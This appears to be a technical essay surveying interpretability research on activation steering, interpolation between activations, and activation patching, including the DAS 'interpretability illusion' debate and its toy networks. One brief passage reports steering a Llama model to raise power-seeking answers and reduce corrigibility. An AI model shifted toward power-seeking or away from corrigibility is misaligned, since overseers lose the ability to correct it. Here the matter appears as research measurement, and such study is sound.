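The midpoint of Monday and Tuesday is nearly on the circle, but the midpoint of Monday and Thursday is near the centre. It is 0.81 from Tuesday and Wednesday, 0.97 from Monday and Thursday, and 1.22 from Saturday, so it is not especially close to any day. Normalisation does little to correct this, because the circle's centre is usually far from the origin. If the component that all weekdays share has length 10, rescaling changes the activation by less than 1%, and the part that identifies the day stays at 22% of its normal strength.

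The ratio in the last column indicates when a straight path is likely to be a good substitute for a curved one. *PersonaManifold* (2026) uses the same ratio for activations that represent different personas. The two paths nearly coincide for some pairs of personas, but for others the straight path crosses a region with no observed personas, where the paper describes the model's behaviour as incoherent.

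### Going around the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested whether following the curve makes a difference. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple addition problems about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28, averaged it over all prompts with the same correct answer, and fitted a curve through the averages.

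They then moved from one average to another, for example from Tuesday to Friday, in 50 steps. At each step they inserted the point into the model while it processed 16 randomly chosen prompts from the same task, and averaged the resulting predictions. Probability moved through the days in order on curved paths, but on straight paths it jumped between nonadjacent days, which they call teleportation. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens together received more probability than any single answer.

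To measure how natural the predictions were, they fitted a second curve, this time through the model's outputs. They averaged the probabilities from unaltered runs for each right answer, took square roots, and drew a smooth curve through the results. The distance between an altered output *p* and a point *q* on this curve is

−log Σᵢ √(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ)

where *i* runs over the possible answers, plus one category for everything else. The distance is zero if the two outputs are identical. If *p* is split evenly between Monday and Thursday and *q* is certain of Monday, the sum is √0.5 and the distance is about 0.35. The energy of a path is the total, over its 50 points, of the distance from each output to the nearest point on the curve.

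| Task | Energy, straight path | Energy, curved path | Fit to activation curve, straight path | Fit to activation curve, path found from outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

Straight paths had about 2.8 times as much energy as curved ones on average. But the weekday total of 0.93 is less than the sum of three of those even splits between Monday and Thursday. Most of the 50 points on a straight weekday path must therefore give outputs close to natural ones, with the unnatural outputs confined to a short stretch. For ages, the total equals about 39 even splits, so unnatural outputs are much more widespread.

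The last two columns come from the reverse experiment. Wurgaft and colleagues chose 20 outputs along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce them. The search started from a straight line and did not use the activation curve, but the path it found bent towards that curve. The fit is an R² value, where 1 means the path lies exactly on the curve. For every task except weekdays, the search included a small penalty on activations whose length differed from that of the endpoints, which could have pushed the path away from the middle. The weekday search had no such penalty and gave a similar result.

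The same approach worked for a two-dimensional concept that the model could only have learned from its prompt. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid and gave the model a long random walk through them. They then fitted a curved sheet to the activations. Moving along one dimension of the sheet shifted the predictions along one dimension of the grid with little effect on the other, while following a straight path again made the predictions jump.

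They also tested a small video model trained to predict the next frame of a game where a car must build up speed to escape a valley. They interpolated between activations for two positions of the car. Along the curve, the decoded frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. Along the straight line, the car was blurred or its position was ambiguous, and then it jumped to its destination. So at least some points on the straight line between two natural states are decoded as a mixture of both rather than as a state in between.

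The reverse experiment is less informative for the video model. The model's "output" is a set of probabilities for the car's position, which the researchers calculate from the distances between an activation and points on the fitted activation curve. Any activation that reproduces the probabilities of a point P on the curve must be about as far from each of those points as P is, so it almost certainly lies near the curve.

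### How much depends on the fitted curve

The language-model results are good evidence that the shape of a path affects the model's predictions, but weaker evidence that the points on the curve are natural activations.

Those points are either averages or fitted values between averages. In the weekday task, each average combines seven prompts that have the same answer but start from different days. Both paths run between averages, so averaging doesn't favour the curved one, but it can hide structure. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Wurgaft and colleagues separated the prompts by how many days they added, and the single circle became a series of rings, which an average over all the prompts would merge. Moving around a ring still took the predictions through the days in order, but the predictions were less certain on the rings for larger numbers of added days.

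The concepts also have a known order. For letters and ages, the researchers supplied that order when fitting the curve. For weekdays and months, they inferred it from the positions of the averages instead of imposing it. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) independently reports that, for every weekday curve it fits, the shortest round trip through the seven averages visits the days in calendar order. There are 360 possible round trips, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. It is much less clear how to choose a curve for refusal or sycophancy, where nobody knows the right order in advance, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave such concepts to future work.

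A more serious problem is that naturalness is measured by distance to a fitted output curve. The curve has to connect Monday to Tuesday, so a prediction split between those two days will probably be near it and count as natural, even if no prompt ever produced that split. A prediction split between Monday and Thursday will be far from the curve. The measure therefore has calendar order built in, and curved paths get some of their advantage from passing through the days in between. This is partly justified, because the model's natural outputs put most of the probability outside the top day on neighbouring days. Still, low energy only means that an output is close to a smooth curve through natural averages, and the model may never have produced an output like it.

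The comparison also varies more than the shape of the path. On a straight path, the researchers replaced the whole activation with the interpolated point. On a curved path, they replaced only its components along the 64 main directions and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Some of the curved path's advantage could come from this extra information. *Spokes, not a Ring* uses a form of edit that avoids the problem, replacing the activation *a* with

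*a* + σ(*u*) − *c*

where *c* is the average over prompts that name the same day and σ(*u*) is the target point on the curve. Everything that distinguishes the prompt from others naming that day stays in place. Because σ(*u*) can be any point, the same edit would work for a straight path too.

Finally, layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model. The model has largely computed its answer by then, so the match between the geometry of the activations and that of the outputs is not very surprising. The match might be much looser in the middle layers, where an activation has more layers left to pass through.

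### Learned curves

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) ran the same four tasks on the chat version of the same model. Straight paths and fitted curved paths both replaced only the 64 main directions, and the difference between their scores nearly disappeared. On weekdays, the straight paths scored 0.1014 and the curved ones 0.1011. On months and ages, the straight paths did slightly better. These scores use the same distance as the totals above, but their sizes aren't comparable.

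Neither path steered the model much, so this is not strong evidence against the importance of curvature. At the end of a weekday path, the target day had a probability of about 5%. A weekday was the model's top prediction at only 4% of the points on straight paths and 5% on curved ones. Two paths that barely affect the output will score about the same whatever their shape. It is unclear why a partial replacement that worked for Wurgaft and colleagues failed here, though the models and prompts were not identical.

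Oozeer and colleagues' own method learns the curve instead of fitting it through labelled averages. They train a small network to place activations so that the distance between any two matches the difference between the model's outputs for them. They then look for the path that is shortest under this distance. The method needs a list of possible answers, but not their order or a label for each prompt.

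On weekdays, the learned paths scored 0.0085 (lower is better), about a twelfth of the score for either of the other methods, and on months they scored less than half as much. But they did worse on letters and much worse on ages, where they scored 0.53 against 0.19 for straight paths. The learned paths reached their destinations more reliably, and on every task the model's top prediction was one of the possible answers at 99% or more of the points. But they sometimes skipped the answers in between, and on ages they passed through only 14% of the intermediate values, compared with 95% for the fitted curve.

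The learned paths also replace the whole activation, unlike the paths they were compared with. The weekday result could therefore come from replacing more of the activation rather than from following a better curve. The missing control is a straight path that replaces the whole activation, which Oozeer and colleagues list as one of the most direct follow-ups. Full replacement can't be an advantage in every setting, though, because the straight paths in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiment also replaced the whole activation and did worse.

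*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which works with text-to-image models, makes the relationship between straight and curved steering explicit. It learns a curve γ and a function *e* that gives an activation's position along it. To move an activation *x* by an amount α, it computes

*x* + γ(*e*(*x*) + α) − γ(*e*(*x*))

If the curve is a straight line, γ(*z*) = *c* + *zw*, the added part is always α*w*, which is ordinary steering. If the curve bends, the added part depends on the starting point. In the weekday circle, for example, the vector from Monday to Tuesday and the vector from Thursday to Friday are 154 degrees apart. No single steering vector could move every day forward by one, because the vector that works on Monday would send Thursday almost directly backwards.

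Curved paths may also help with concepts that have no obvious order. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) re-describe activations using products of their entries, find a straight direction there, and translate each step back into an ordinary activation. This produces a curved path that starts from the current activation and doesn't need a second activation as its endpoint. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, steering along this path raised the probability of choosing power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. It did slightly worse than straight steering for corrigibility, with 17 points compared with 21.

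The results were mixed when the models wrote freely. In the same Llama model, straight steering increased rudeness by 85.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the curved method increased it by 26.1. In a Phi model, the curved method increased it by 100 points and straight steering by 61. These tests measure how strongly a method changes behaviour, not how close it keeps points to the data. Raval and colleagues found that their method kept points closer to the data on artificial spheres with high curvature, but a method designed for curves should do best there.

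### Plateaus along a straight line

The jumps between weekdays resemble an earlier finding about straight paths in general. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) interpolated between activations after the first layer and measured how far the final-layer activation moved from its starting value. For many pairs of prompts, this distance hardly changed at first, then rose sharply, then levelled off. It would have risen steadily if the model responded to a mixture in proportion to how much of each activation it contained.

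In one example, the two prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", and the model's most likely next words were "quiet" and "a" respectively. As the last activation moved from its value for the first prompt to its value for the second, the output stayed close to the first prompt's output for part of the way and then switched to the second's. The difference between the scores for "quiet" and "a" followed a similar pattern, so the switch wasn't just an artefact of measuring distances between activations.

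For pairs with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was nearly steady. Janiak and colleagues interpret this to mean that similar prompts share a stable region, where the output changes little, while dissimilar prompts occupy different regions with a sharp boundary between them. They illustrated the two patterns with only three pairs of each kind in a small Qwen2 model, although a larger analysis supported the link between the patterns and similarity. Similar and dissimilar pairs differed less in bigger Qwen2 models.

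They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The transitions were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training. In untrained models, the change was close to steady. So the plateaus develop through training rather than automatically from passing a mixture through many layers. Janiak and colleagues report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not for Gemma.

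The unrelated passages are a less clean test than the matched sentences. The researchers replaced only the activation at the last token, so the earlier tokens always came from the first passage. Even at the far end of the line, where the activation was the second passage's own, it was in the wrong context. The matched sentences avoid this problem because they differ only in their last word.

If straight paths have plateaus, a midpoint may act like one of the endpoints instead of a blend. Suppose the output switches abruptly 60% of the way along. The midpoint then gives almost the same output as the starting activation, and a researcher who tested only that point might conclude that the second activation's concept had no influence. Testing only a point 70% of the way along might lead them to conclude the same about the first activation's concept. Distinguishing a switch from a gradual change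 requires testing many points along the line.

The middle of a plateau may be far from any natural activation yet produce an almost natural output, so distance from the manifold doesn't necessarily mean an unnatural output. The output can also stay nearly constant while much changes inside the model. In the small Qwen2 model, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign between the two ends of a line that seemed to cross only one boundary between stable regions. So the threshold effects that make averages unreliable in a single layer don't necessarily have much effect on the final output. We can't tell from the plateaus alone whether later layers correct the altered activation or are insensitive to the change.

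Most of these results concern the first layer. When Janiak and colleagues interpolated after layer 7 of a 28-layer Qwen2 model, the curves were smoother but still had a noticeable jump near the middle. In the weekday experiment, jumps appeared much later, in layer 28 of 32. Two plateaus with a brief transition would explain the low total energy there, but energy summed over a path doesn't show where the unnatural outputs occur, so it is only suggestive evidence of that shape.

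### Mixing words at the input

Some evidence suggests that models treat mixtures as meaningful. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) mixed the vectors that a model looks up for tokens before the first layer runs. They gave Llama 3 questions in which one word was a mixture of "apples" and "bananas". As the share of bananas increased, the model's answer to whether the mixture was red moved from yes to no, while its answer to whether the mixture was a fruit stayed yes.

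The fruit result could arise because both words contain a common "fruit" component, which any mixture of them keeps at full strength. It could also arise if the model treats the mixture as apples up to some point and as bananas after it, because both are fruits. When the researchers told models to repeat the mixed word, the only likely answers were related to apples and bananas. They conclude that the mixture doesn't correspond to any other existing word, but this result is also consistent with both explanations.

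A question about colour is a better test. When asked for the most common colour of the mixture, Llama 3 answered red at the apple end, yellow at the banana end, and green in between. Marro and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 1 and Mistral, and partly in Gemma 2. They suggest that these models represent a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow.

There is a simpler explanation, since apples and bananas can both be green. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the two real words, and that mixing them has the effect of averaging the scores from which the model calculates its probabilities:

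| Colour | Apples | Bananas | Average of the probabilities | Result of averaging the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 60% | 5% | 32.5% | 26% |
| Green | 35% | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| Yellow | 5% | 70% | 37.5% | 29% |

Averaging the scores puts green first, because it is the only colour that is reasonably likely for both fruits. Green also becomes more likely than it was for either fruit alone. These numbers are invented, and a real model does much more than average scores, but the example shows that an unexpected answer at the midpoint doesn't have to mean the model is representing a new concept.

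The same effect might explain some of the paper's broader results. Marro and colleagues tested six models on 50 pairs of objects, with four yes-or-no questions about each pair. If mixtures were always intermediate, the probability of each answer would stay between its values at the two ends. In about 21% of the usable cases, the probability went outside that range by at least 5 percentage points. The rate ranged from 10% for Gemma 2 to 32% for Llama 3.

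Marro and colleagues describe the transitions as smooth, but their own measurements suggest that many are fairly abrupt. They divided the steepest slope of each transition by the total change in probability. If position along the line runs from 0 to 1, a steady change would score 1. The average score was 6.2, and at that slope the whole change would take about 16% of the path. Small fluctuations can inflate the score when the total change is small, so the typical transition may be gentler than this. Smooth transitions are still compatible with plateaus, because a curve can be smooth everywhere and make most of its change in a short stretch.

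In the same study, models handled an artificial input surprisingly well. The researchers gave models a sentence containing "apple" four times and reduced the weight of those four tokens in the attention layers, as if each lasted for less than a full step. When asked how many fruits the sentence mentioned, Llama 3 gave answers from one to four depending on the weight, whereas the researchers expected an ordinary interpretation of language to predict either four or nonsense.

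A likely explanation is that attention adds up contributions from earlier tokens, and halving a token's weight halves its contribution before the total is rescaled. Four nearly identical tokens at half weight therefore contribute about as much as two at full weight. The resulting state may be very close to the one produced by a sentence with two apples, even though no text contains half an apple token.

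### Where the mixing happens

If you mix "apples" and "bananas" at the input, every layer processes the mixture, and every later token that attends to that position receives information computed from it. If you instead mix two activations in layer 15, the first 14 layers have already processed one of the original words, and later tokens can still receive the results through attention in those layers. Those tokens may then get information about "apples" from the early layers and about a mixture from the later ones. Experiments at the last token, such as those by Janiak and colleagues and Wurgaft and colleagues, largely avoid this conflict when they measure only the next prediction, because no later token has yet attended to the altered position.

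What a mixture represents also depends on the layer. At the input, the vector for "apples" is the same in every sentence, so a mixture combines only two words. In a middle layer, the activation also holds information about grammar, topic and the model's next prediction. Interpolating between activations from two sentences mixes all of this, and there may be no sentence that produces the result. But an input mixture goes through many more layers, each of which can make a gradual change sharper.

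A model's reaction to mixtures also depends on its training. The models that Marro and colleagues tested had learned from ordinary text, in which every input is a single token, so their reactions to mixtures are by-products of that training. Some reasoning methods use mixtures on purpose. In soft thinking, for example, the model's next input is a combination of the vectors for several candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of the vector for one chosen token. If an ordinary model also has plateaus at the input, the other candidates may have almost no effect when one token has 90% of the weight.

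When a model is trained to use such mixtures, however, the activations they produce belong to its natural distribution. If it reasons well with mixtures, that is evidence that a network can learn to use them, but not that a model trained only on single tokens already does.

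## Exchanging part of a state: right answers through the wrong pathway

Interpolation blends two whole activations, whereas activation patching can replace part of one run's state with the same part from another run. Each part of the patched state then comes from an ordinary run, which isn't true after averaging or adding a vector. But the parts may never have occurred together, and later layers may respond to the combination in a way they never respond to text.

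### Patching a coordinate or a direction

The simplest exchange replaces a single number. Patching the first coordinate of (3, 4) with the one from (1, 7) gives (1, 4). But models seem to represent many concepts as directions that involve a large number of coordinates, so researchers also patch along directions. If *b* is the activation in the run being altered, *s* is the activation from the source run, and *v* is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

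*b* + (*s*·*v* − *b*·*v*)*v*

This replaces the amount of *v* in *b* with the amount in *s* and leaves everything perpendicular to *v* unchanged. Patching a subspace does the same for several perpendicular directions at once. Unlike in steering, the size of the change depends on the pair of runs, and it is zero if both contain the same amount of *v*.

There are infinitely many directions to choose from, so a popular method called distributed alignment search (DAS) learns one. In the IOI sentence about Mary and John, for example, "Mary" appears twice and the right answer is "John". A researcher might suspect that GPT-2 small keeps a record of whether the repeated name came first or second. To find that record with DAS, they would:

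1. Collect pairs of prompts that differ only in the order of the two names.
2. Work out what the model should answer if the record came from the other prompt. Here it should wrongly repeat "Mary".
3. Patch along a random direction and measure how strongly the model prefers that answer.
4. Adjust the direction by gradient descent to strengthen the preference, without changing the model's weights.
5. Test the direction on new pairs.

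Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new pairs for which the patched model gives the predicted answer. The training depends only on the output, so DAS can find a direction that creates unnatural states or relies on a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

### Natural parts in an unnatural combination

Grant and colleagues prove that exchanging coordinates can produce an unnatural state even when both original states are natural. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius *r*. Measured from the centre, the source state is (*u*₁, *u*₂) and the state being altered is (*w*₁, *w*₂). Taking the first coordinate from the source gives (*u*₁, *w*₂), whose distance from the centre is

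√(*u*₁² + *w*₂²)

Each coordinate can be as large as *r*, and both can be that large at once because they come from different states. If the source is (*r*, 0) and the other state is (0, *r*), the patched state is (*r*, *r*). Its distance from the centre is *r*√2, about 41% more than the disc's radius.

That is the worst case for the disc. If you pick both states uniformly at random from the disc, only about 9.5% of the patched states fall outside it. But when the activations form a ring, like those for weekdays and months, nearly every exchange produces a point off the ring, because each first coordinate goes with at most two second coordinates.

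Grant and colleagues also prove a more general result. A set of states contains the result of every possible exchange only if it contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. Each value in such a combination occurs in some natural state, so you can build the combination by copying in one value at a time. If no exchange leaves the set, the finished combination must be in the set too. Among convex regions (those with no holes or dents), only a box with sides parallel to the axes has this property.

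So if one coordinate limits the values another can take, at least one exchange will produce a state outside the natural region. A typical exchange may still stay inside it, and the model may respond normally to one that doesn't. DAS learns its own axes, so it could in principle find directions along which natural values vary independently, but its usual training doesn't optimize for this.

In real models, Grant and colleagues measured three common kinds of intervention:

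- adding a difference between averages, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model
- replacing activations with their reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, in the same model
- patching a learned subspace in a 7-billion-parameter model, using a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to patch

They compared the altered states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance you would move the points in one set to turn it into the other. As a baseline, they measured the distance between natural states and the natural states that each intervention was meant to reproduce. The distance exceeded the baseline for all three methods. The sparse autoencoder result matters for patching too, because researchers who edit an autoencoder's features often pass the reconstruction to the next layer.

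But this distance counts all directions equally, including ones that later layers ignore. Grant and colleagues say their measurements show only that the altered states diverge from natural ones, not that conclusions drawn from these methods are wrong.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the claim a researcher is making, and pernicious if it undermines that claim.

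The clearest harmless cases are changes that have no effect on the next step of the computation. If a layer multiplies its input *h* by a matrix *W*, adding any vector *n* in the null space of *W*, where *Wn* = 0, makes no difference because *W*(*h* + *n*) = *Wh*. For example, if a unit computes *x*₁ + *x*₂, changing (2, 1) to (3, 0) leaves its output at 3. This is harmless if the claim is about the unit's output, but not if it is about how much each input contributes, since the second input's contribution has gone from 1 to 0.

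Grant and colleagues extend this idea to all the computation after a given layer. A change is in the behavioural null space if it never alters the final output for a stated set of states. Such a change can still alter activations in the layers in between, so it may undermine a claim about how the model reaches its answers without affecting a claim about the answers themselves.

A patch can also be harmless because later layers use only part of the information in a value. Suppose a model stores the sentiment of a review as a number, and later layers use only its sign. The number is usually about 5 in long positive reviews and about 1 in short ones. Patching the number from a short review into a long one creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the sign is still positive, so the output doesn't change. The patch can still support the claim that this number carries sentiment, but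 it would be poor evidence about what the model's states for long reviews look like.

Researchers sometimes want a divergence in the null space, because to check that the model ignores a direction, they have to change the activation along it and see whether the change has any effect.

Pernicious divergence usually involves a hidden pathway. If a patch makes a model choose class A through a hidden pathway, that shows the patch can produce the choice, but not how the model normally makes it. The same altered state can therefore be harmless to one claim and pernicious to another, which is why Grant and colleagues say no complete list of harmless divergences can apply to every claim.

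### A flip through a silent unit

Grant and colleagues' toy network also shows how an intervention can succeed through a hidden pathway. These are the weights of its three units, which output zero instead of anything negative:

| | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | *x*₄ | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

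A positive total means class A. The class-A states average to [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0] and the class-B states to [0, 0, 1, 0.5]. Subtracting the class-B average from the class-A average gives [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5], and adding this difference to a class-B state should turn it into a class-A state.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0, 1, 0], natural class A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
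| [0, 1, 1, 0], natural class A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| [0, 0, 1, 0], natural class B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [0, 0, 1, 1], natural class B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5], first class-B state plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5], second class-B state plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0], average of the class-A states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intervention works on both class-B states, giving them the same two scores that natural class-A states get. The first flip comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural states, but the output doesn't reveal this problem.

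The second flip comes from unit 1, which also responds to a natural class-A state, so it doesn't involve a hidden pathway. But here the unit responds not quite in the normal way. The first two inputs add 0.5, which only cancels the unit's constant of −0.5. The remaining 0.25, which pushes it over its threshold for class A, comes from *x*₄, an input that is positive only in a natural class-B state.

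#### Projecting onto the convex hull

As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered state to the nearest point in the convex hull of the natural class-A states, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Here, the hull is the line segment between the two natural states. Both altered states move to its midpoint, [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0], where unit 3 is inactive and the network no longer outputs class A. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the divergence, not a natural mechanism, caused the original flip.

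However, the midpoint is the average of the two class-A states, and the network doesn't classify it as class A either. All three units are exactly at their thresholds there. We can't learn much about the intervention from a failed flip at that point, because even a perfect method of inserting the class-A average would fail.

The midpoint is also the only point on the segment with this problem. At [0.6, 0.4, 1, 0], for example, unit 1 outputs 0.05, so the network chooses class A. The class average would be this point if 60% of class-A inputs produced the first state and 40% the second. Adding the new difference to the first class-B state would still flip the output to class A through unit 3 alone, but after projection onto the hull, the output would now stay in class A because of unit 1. The projection would then seem to confirm a natural mechanism, even though the intervention worked through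 the same hidden pathway as before.

In this network, projection does prevent the intervention from activating any ReLU unit in the next layer that is inactive on every class-A state, because averaging can't switch such a unit on. But as before, this guarantee doesn't cover later layers or most language models. The hull can also include states unlike any natural one, such as those in the empty centre of a ring.

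#### A change that stays dormant

An intervention can also seem to work in one context and fail in another. Grant and colleagues show this by adding a third class, C, and a number *c* that represents the context. If *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ are the outputs of the three units, the scores are

- class A: *u*₁ + *u*₂ + 0.5*u*₃
- class B: 0.25
- class C: *u*₃ + *c* − 1

The network chooses the option with the highest score, and chooses A if A and B tie. After the flip through unit 3, *u*₃ is 0.5 and the other two outputs are zero. The scores are 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and *c* − 0.5 for C. The network therefore chooses A when *c* is at most 0.75, and C when *c* is higher.

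On natural states *u*₃ is zero, so C wins only when *c* is above 1.25. When *c* is between 0.75 and 1.25, the altered network chooses C, although no natural state would make it do that. A researcher who tested the intervention only with *c* at zero would find that it worked. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, and point out that nobody can rule one out completely without testing every context.

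### Are dormant pathways an illusion?

Language models may contain similar pathways. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that DAS can find a direction that produces the right answer even in a part of the model that isn't involved in the task. They say this creates an illusion of interpretability.

They argue that patching along a direction changes the output as intended only if the activation along it differs between the two runs and that difference affects later layers. A direction that the model really uses meets both requirements, but DAS can also meet them by combining two unrelated directions. One is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but doesn't affect later layers. The other is dormant, meaning that it would affect later layers but hardly varies on natural inputs. If you patch along the sum of the two, the variation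 in the disconnected direction moves the activation along the dormant one.

They illustrate this with a network that copies its input. It maps an input *x* to the hidden state (*x*, 0, *x*), then outputs twice the second number plus the third. The first number is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is 0 for every input, and the third carries the signal. If the input is 1, the hidden state is (1, 0, 1). Patching in the third number from a run with an input of 5 gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) from the same run instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 5, although the third number hasn't changed.

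#### Evidence from GPT-2

MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the order of the names in the IOI task. They searched the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to play no significant part in the task, and the residual stream just after it.

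They measured success by the percentage by which a patch reduced the difference between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. At 100% the two scores are equal on average, and above 100% the wrong name scores higher.

| What they patched | MLP at layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
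| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of its effect, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. Every direction there can affect some later computation, so Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as disconnected if the three attention heads that copy the right name don't read it.

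They also found an effective direction in an MLP with random weights, where the effect was stronger than in the trained MLP. This is good evidence that finding such a direction reveals little about what the MLP has learned.

In a larger GPT-2 model, they found directions along which patching changed the facts the model gave, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Again, the effect disappeared without the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. They showed that patching along one direction is closely related to a well-known method that edits facts by slightly changing an MLP's weights. This could explain why the method works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

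#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that nothing prevents a layer's activations from naturally varying along directions that later layers ignore, so even a correct direction will usually have a disconnected part.

They apply this removal test to the copying network. The correct direction is the third number, (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction keeps only 20% of its effect and fails the test.

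But the 20% arises because the remainder is shorter than 1, and the formula for patching along a direction requires a length of exactly 1. Rescaling the remainder to that length gives (0, 0.894, 0.447), and patching along it changes the hidden state to (1, 1.6, 1.8), with an output of 5. The correct direction therefore keeps its full effect. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale the remainder, but they say that this would make the correct direction look even worse. The supposedly illusory direction also keeps its full effect, because its remainder points the same way, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. It may be able to in GPT-2, where the connected part of the MLP has up to 768 dimensions instead of one.

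Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the learned MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They report accuracies of around 85% in their own work on another task. They add that a percentage reduction in preference can mislead, because a model whose confidence falls from 50.5% to 50.25% has lost about half its preference without changing its behaviour.

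That is true, but GPT-2's preference in this task is much stronger, at about 33 to 1 on average. A reduction of 46.7% would bring it down to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large reduction for one component when several contribute to the same signal.

Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction might only insert one particular answer. The IOI experiment doesn't have this problem, because the direction was tested on new names and sentence templates.

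The two groups agree on the main measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, their learned direction was 70% accurate in the residual stream and 4% accurate in the MLP. Geiger, who worked on both DAS and the reply, also co-authored the conference version of the original paper. In it, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say the effect seems to be strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset.

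#### Dormant or cancelling?

The remaining disagreement is largely about how to describe the same numbers. In the copying network, you can say that the second number is dormant. You can also describe the hidden state using the sum and difference of the first two directions. The input then reaches the output along three routes, which contribute *x*, −*x* and *x*. The first two normally cancel, but if you patch only one of them, they no longer do.

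Grant and colleagues give an example of cancelling in which every patched number is natural. A network computes

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + 0.5*h*₃ + 0.5*h*₄

and *h*₁ always equals *h*₂, so only the last two numbers normally matter. The state [1, 1, 1, 1] gives 1, and [3, 3, −1, −1] gives −1. Patching only *h*₂ from the second state into the first gives [1, 3, 1, 1], and the output is −1. It exactly matches the source run, although the numbers that normally determine the answer haven't changed. They consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practice.

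Makelov and colleagues also think cancelling is the less likely description for GPT-2. They expect to find an effective direction in almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if signals cancelled so precisely in all of those MLPs. Wu and colleagues would see a well-supported case as interesting evidence of hidden causal structure. Under either description, the MLP's net contribution to the IOI task is close to zero in ordinary runs, so the learned direction doesn't explain how GPT-2 normally chooses the name.

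### When a part does more than the whole

Makelov and colleagues consider the learned direction in the residual stream faithful to the model's computation. Yet changing the state along this direction had a puzzlingly larger effect than replacing the entire residual stream at that position (140.7% compared with 123.6%).

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let Δ be the difference between the source activation and the original one, and let *g* measure how strongly the output responds to a change in each coordinate. If the later layers are roughly linear over this range,

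effect of patching the whole state = *g*·Δ

effect of patching along *d* = (*g*·*d*)(*d*·Δ)

The effects of exchanging each direction in a complete perpendicular set add up to the effect of exchanging the whole state. Exchanging one direction can therefore have a larger effect than exchanging the whole state only if the combined effect of the others is opposite.

For example, suppose Δ is (1, 0) and *g* is (1, 1). Patching the whole state changes the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and *g* changes it by 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole state because it also moves the second coordinate, which the input never changes. If *g* is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state doesn't change the output, but patching along the new halfway direction changes it by 0.5. This second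 case is the simplest form of Makelov and colleagues' illusion, with a disconnected first coordinate and a dormant second one.

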